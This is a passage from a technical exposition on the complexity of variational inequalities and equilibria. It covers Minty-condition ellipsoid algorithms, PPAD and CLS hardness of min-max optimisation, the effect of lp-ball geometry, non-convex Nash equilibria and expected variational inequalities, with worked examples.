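which prove that F is not monotone, as (4, 0) and (0, 4) do in the market with economies of scale. Users therefore don't need to know in advance whether F is monotone. If it is not, the algorithm may still return a solution. Daskalakis and colleagues use this to compute fixed points, where their method has to solve many VIs without knowing which of them are monotone.

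### Minty's condition

*A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Variational Inequalities under the Minty Condition* (Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues, 2025) extends polynomial-time computation to every bounded Lipschitz F with a Minty solution. Earlier methods for this class, such as extragradient, take time polynomial in 1/ε.

Without monotonicity, the solutions of the VI may not form a convex set, so a cut may separate some of them from the others. The Minty solutions do form a convex set, but checking whether a point is one of them is intractable in general. The new algorithm therefore keeps its ellipsoid around the Minty solutions but tests whether the centre is an ε-approximate solution of the ordinary VI. This test only requires minimising a linear function over K.

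There may be only one Minty solution, and a single point has no volume. The ellipsoid can then become very thin without its centre ever being an approximate solution. In the game where player 1 minimises xy and player 2 maximises it, F(a) = (y, −x) at a = (x, y), so ⟨F(a), a⟩ = 0 and every cut passes through the equilibrium at the origin. The algorithm avoids this by taking the trial step of the extragradient method, ã = Proj_K(a − ηF(a)), and then cutting through the point a, perpendicular to F(ã) instead of F(a). If the trial step stays inside K, ⟨F(ã), a⟩ = η(x² + y²), so the origin lies strictly inside the half that the algorithm keeps.

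The same holds for any Minty solution x*. If F has Lipschitz constant L, then

⟨F(ã), a − x*⟩ ≥ ⟨F(ã), a − ã⟩ ≥ ⟨F(a), a − ã⟩ − L‖a − ã‖² ≥ (1/η − L)‖a − ã‖².

These steps use the Minty inequality at ã, the Lipschitz condition and the angle condition for nearest points. For η < 1/L, the last expression is positive unless a solves the VI, and it is at least a constant times ε² if the gap at a is larger than ε. Every cut therefore leaves some space around x*, so the ellipsoid's volume can't fall below a certain level. The volume would reach that level after polynomially many rounds, so the algorithm must find an ε-approximate solution before then.

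This solution need not be near a Minty solution or, if costs are not convex, near a Nash equilibrium. Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues prove that finding an approximate Minty solution can take about 1/ε evaluations of F, even with one variable. For example, suppose a player's cost is flat except for a small step somewhere, a few times ε wide. The minima lie on the lower side of the step, but we have to find the step to know which side that is.

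For some non-convex costs, however, the algorithm does find a global minimum. A cost f with minimum x* is quasar-convex if, for some λ between 0 and 1 (λ > 0),

f(x) − f(x*) ≤ (1/λ)⟨∇f(x), x − x*⟩ for every x in K.

The left side is never negative, so x* is a Minty solution. The right side is at most 1/λ times the VI gap, so a point with a small gap has nearly the lowest possible cost. Star-convex costs are the case λ = 1.

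### A certificate that no Minty solution exists

If F has no Minty solution, the ellipsoid may shrink too far without the algorithm finding a solution. The algorithm then returns a probability distribution over points x of K such that, for some γ > 0,

E⟨F(x), y − x⟩ ≥ γ for every y in K,

where E is the average over the distribution. This proves that there is no Minty solution, because the inequality for a Minty solution x* would give E⟨F(x), x* − x⟩ ≤ 0.

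In the coordination game with costs ½x_1² − 2x_1x_2 and ½x_2² − 2x_1x_2, one certificate of this kind is the distribution that puts probability ½ on each of (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The inner products are 2 − y_1 − y_2 at (1, 1) and 2 + y_1 + y_2 at (−1, −1), so their average is 2 for every y.

The algorithm therefore returns either an ε-approximate solution or a certificate with γ of order ε² in polynomial time. Each task is hard on its own. Finding a solution of a general VI is PPAD-complete, and deciding whether a certificate exists is NP-complete, even for two-player convex games. The combined task is easier because the algorithm may return whichever it finds.

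### Two-player matrix games

Convexity alone does not make equilibria easy to compute. Two-player matrix games are convex, but Chen, Deng and Teng (2007) proved in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* that finding an equilibrium of such a game is PPAD-complete. They also showed that no algorithm can find an ε-approximate equilibrium in time polynomial in the size of the game and 1/ε unless every problem in PPAD has a polynomial-time algorithm. Monotone matrix games, such as zero-sum games, are tractable, but few matrix games are monotone.

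An ε-Nash equilibrium is a little easier to compute when ε is fixed. If all costs lie between 0 and 1 and each player has n options, there is always an ε-Nash equilibrium in which each player mixes only about (log n)/ε² options. Trying all such mixtures takes roughly n^(log n) time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. According to *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), Aviad Rubinstein later proved, under suitable assumptions, that polynomial time is not enough when ε is a small enough constant.

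### Min-max problems

In a two-player zero-sum game, player 1 minimises f(x, y) and player 2 maximises it. If f is convex in x and concave in y, the game gradient is monotone, so the game is tractable. Otherwise, the usual goal is to find a stationary point, which on a product set is a solution of the VI.

With a single player, finding a stationary point is relatively easy. While the VI gap exceeds ε, each gradient descent step lowers the cost by at least a constant times ε², so at most about 1/ε² steps are needed. The problem has a solution because the cost cannot keep improving forever. PLS (polynomial local search) is the class of search problems that also have a solution for this reason. A PLS problem has a finite set of candidates and efficient procedures to score a candidate and to find a better neighbour or confirm that there is none. Repeated improvement always ends, but may take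 exponentially many steps. Problems in both PPAD and PLS form the class CLS. Finding a stationary point of a smooth function on a box is CLS-complete if ε may be exponentially small.

In a min-max problem, a step that helps one player may hurt the other, so f does not keep falling. Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis proved in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (2020) that finding approximate stationary points is PPAD-hard if the players share a constraint. The reductions take a hard VI with mapping F and set

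f(x, y) = ⟨F(x), x − y⟩,

with a shared constraint that keeps x close to y. Player 2's slope is then F(x), and player 1's is F(x) plus a term that nearly vanishes when x is close to y. Testing the joint VI with moves that take both players to the same point z gives 2⟨F(x), z − x⟩, up to a small error. A stationary point therefore yields a solution of the original VI. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) adds that if the players have different constraints, the problem is PPAD-hard even when f is bilinear. On a product set, bilinear games are tractable.

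For product sets the question stayed open until February 2026, when Bernasconi and Castiglioni proved PPAD-hardness on the cube in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*. Without a shared constraint, it is difficult to keep x close to y, because if one player gains by moving closer, the other gains by moving away. Bernasconi and Castiglioni instead build a game that contains two PPAD-hard problems, a circuit of logic gates with feedback and a linear VI. The distance between two blocks of variables, one for each player, represents each value in the circuit. If all these distances are consistent with the gates, the stationary point solves the circuit problem. If one distance is small when it should be large, the two blocks nearly agree, and their common value solves the linear VI. Every approximate stationary point therefore solves one of the two hard problems. The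 result holds even when 1/ε is only polynomial in d, so unless PPAD problems can be solved in polynomial time, no algorithm for these games can match the speed of gradient descent for one player.

*The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, June 2026) extends this hardness result to quadratic f, for which F is affine (linear plus a constant). The problem remains PPAD-hard even if f contains no squares and each variable appears in at most three terms. The hardness comes from products of two variables that belong to the same player, since without them f would be bilinear. The theorem also covers zero-sum games between two teams whose members share a goal but choose separately.

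High accuracy can be hard to reach even with few variables. If each player chooses one number between 0 and 1, finding a stationary point is CLS-hard, and *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (2026) shows that every deterministic method needs at least about 1/√ε evaluations in the worst case to reach accuracy ε.

### The shape of the set

For affine F, the shape of K can decide whether the VI is tractable. The ℓp norm of x is (|x_1|^p + ... + |x_d|^p)^(1/p), and the unit ℓp ball contains the points with norm at most 1. In the plane it is a square standing on its corner for p = 1 and a disc for p = 2, and as p grows it approaches the square with sides parallel to the axes, which is the ball for p = ∞. In November 2026 Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan (2026), in *On the Role of Geometry in Solving Variational Inequalities*, completed the classification for these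 balls:

| Set K | F | Complexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean ball (p = 2) | Affine | Polynomial time | Any ε > 0 |
| Euclidean ball (p = 2) | Quadratic | PPAD-complete | 1/ε polynomial in d |
| ℓp ball, p strictly between 1 and ∞ but not 2 | Affine | PPAD-complete | 1/ε polynomial in d |
| ℓ1 ball | Affine | PPAD-complete | 1/ε polynomial in d |
| ℓ∞ ball (cube) | Affine | PPAD-complete | Constant ε |

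The Euclidean ball is different because the outward normal at a boundary point x is a multiple of x itself. Let F(x) = Ax + b. At a solution on the boundary, −F(x) points straight out of the ball, so

(A + λI)x = −b for some λ ≥ 0.

For a given λ, this is a system of linear equations, so the only difficulty is finding λ. On any other ℓp ball with 1 < p < ∞, coordinate i of the normal is proportional to |x_i|^(p−2)x_i, which is not linear in x_i. This nonlinearity is enough to simulate logic gates, even though F is affine.

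For example, let F(x) = (−2x_1 − x_2 − 3, x_1 − 2x_2 − 1) on the unit disc. F is not monotone, and its only zero lies outside the disc. For a given λ, the solution of F(x) + λx = 0 has length √(10/((λ − 2)² + 1)). This length is 1.41 at λ = 0, which is too long, and 0.52 at λ = 8, which fits in the disc. Bisection between these values gives λ = 4 (too long), then 6 (short enough), then 5, where the length is exactly 1. The solution is (1, 0), where −F = (5, 0) points straight out of the disc.

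In general, the test can succeed at one λ and fail at a larger one, but bisection still works as long as it keeps a failure at the lower end and a success at the upper end. When the two ends are close, the point at the upper end nearly satisfies the equations for the lower one, but it may lie well inside the ball. The algorithm searches along the segment from this point to a suitable point outside the ball and stops just inside the boundary. The equations stay nearly satisfied along the segment. The algorithm needs neither monotonicity nor Minty's condition.

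This advantage disappears when F is quadratic. Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan construct hard problems in which every solution lies inside the ball, where F must be zero. Quadratic equations can produce the non-linear functions needed for logic gates. For example, α − tβ = 1 and β + tα = 0 give α = 1/(1 + t²).

When several players choose independently, K is the product of their action sets, which is not a ball. The Euclidean result therefore applies to games only when the players share a constraint such as x_1² + ... + x_N² ≤ R². In that case, if each player's cost is quadratic and convex in that player's own action, the algorithm finds an approximate generalised Nash equilibrium, regardless of how the players affect one another's costs.

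### Nash equilibria of non-convex games

Deciding whether a game with non-convex costs has a pure Nash equilibrium, meaning one in which nobody randomises, is NP-hard, as Kosohorská and colleagues note. A small construction shows why. Suppose that we want to know whether some of the whole numbers a_1, ..., a_n add up to T, which is a classic NP-complete problem. Let one player choose z_1, ..., z_n between 0 and 1 at cost

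h(z) = (a_1z_1 + ... + a_nz_n − T)² + z_1(1 − z_1) + ... + z_n(1 − z_n).

This cost is zero exactly when every z_i is 0 or 1 and the chosen numbers add up to T. Two other players choose x and y between −1 and 1, with costs h(z)(x − y)² and −h(z)(x − y)². If some of the numbers add up to T, the first player makes h(z) zero, and the other two have no reason to move. Otherwise h(z) is always positive, and the other two play the pursuit and escape game, which has no pure equilibrium. So the game has an equilibrium only if the answer is yes. The VI has a solution in either case, for example at any point where x = y and z meets the first player's first-order condition.

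Even when a local equilibrium must exist, finding one can be harder than solving the VI. Kontogiannis, Panageas and Pollatos (2026), in *The Computational Complexity of Avoiding Strict Saddle Points in Constrained Optimization*, study two players who choose numbers between 0 and 1 and share the same cost. An (ε, r)-local equilibrium is a pair of choices at which neither player can save more than ε by moving a distance of at most r. With the cost scaled so that its slopes and second derivatives are at most about 1, the difficulty depends on how ε compares with r:

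| Accuracy | Complexity |
|---|---|
| ε ≥ r | Trivial: every pair of choices qualifies |
| r² ≤ ε < r | CLS-complete |
| ε = cr^(2+γ), with 0 < γ ≤ 1 | PLS-hard |
| ε = cr^(2+γ), with γ > 1 | At least as hard as NP-complete problems |

At an exact solution of the VI, a player who moves a distance r can lower their cost by at most about ½r², so first derivatives are enough for the second row. For greater accuracy, the algorithm must also avoid points where a player's cost curves downwards. This is PLS-hard, even though the players can always improve until they reach a local equilibrium, because any move that helps one also helps the other.

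The same paper links this difficulty to continuity. Suppose a single player has the cost (x² − 1)², which has minima at −1 and 1 and a local maximum at 0. A continuous rule that always moves downhill goes left from points just left of 0 and right from points just right of it, so it must have a rest point at 0. More generally, unless every PLS problem is in CLS, no efficient continuous update rule can guarantee that all its approximate rest points satisfy both the first-order and second-order conditions.

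### Expected variational inequalities

Another way around the hardness results is to accept a probability distribution over points instead of a single point. Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Variational Inequalities*, define a solution as a distribution over K with

E⟨F(x), φ(x) − x⟩ ≥ −ε for every φ in Φ,

where Φ is a chosen set of maps from K to itself. Each φ is a rule for deviating from x. A point that solves the VI, taken with probability one, always qualifies.

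The difficulty depends on which maps Φ contains. If it contains every map, φ can send each x to the point that attains the VI gap at x. The average gap is then at most ε, so at least one point of the distribution is an ε-approximate solution of the VI, and the problem is PPAD-hard. If Φ contains only linear maps, Zhang and colleagues solve the problem in time polynomial in d and log(1/ε), even if F is not monotone.

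The algorithm uses the ellipsoid method to search for a linear map φ from K to itself that makes the inner product ⟨F(x), φ(x) − x⟩ negative at every x, although no such map exists because every linear map from K to itself has a fixed point, where the inner product is zero. Each round computes a fixed point of the current candidate map, which is easy for a linear map, and uses it to rule out part of the remaining search region. After polynomially many rounds, the fixed points found, with suitable probabilities, form the required distribution.

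A random x can approximately satisfy the VI on average even when F is discontinuous and no single point does. For example, on the interval [−1, 1], let F(x) be 1 for positive x and −1 otherwise. The VI gap is at least 1 at every point. But if x is 0 or a small δ > 0, with probability ½ each, the expected value of F(x)(y − x) is −δ/2 for every y in the interval.

In games, these distributions are closely related to correlated equilibria, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a joint action and privately recommends to each player their part of it, and no player can gain by disobeying. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, players must decide whether to follow the mediator before they hear the recommendation. If the game is convex and Φ contains only constant maps, which send every x to the same y, the tangent inequality implies that the players'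 expected savings from switching to fixed actions add up to at most ε. This condition is slightly weaker than a coarse correlated equilibrium, because one player's saving could offset another's loss. Adding maps that change only one player's action removes this gap. In matrix games, if Φ contains all linear maps, every solution is a correlated equilibrium, but some correlated equilibria are not solutions, because a linear map can make one player's new action depend on what the others were going to do.

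The certificate for the coordination game is an example. If a mediator recommends (1, 1) or (−1, −1) with equal probability, each player has a cost of −1.5. A player who ignores the mediator and always plays y has an average cost of ½y², which is at least 0.

With non-convex costs, the inequality limits only the average first-order gain, so a player may still lower their cost by making a large move. The distribution also need not yield a solution of the VI. If the mediator recommends (1, 1) with probability ¾ and (−1, −1) with probability ¼, constant deviations still don't help, but the average recommendation is (½, ½), which does not solve the VI. The average is always a solution if ⟨F(x), y − x⟩ is concave in x for every y. Every monotone affine F satisfies this condition, including those of two-player zero-sum matrix games.
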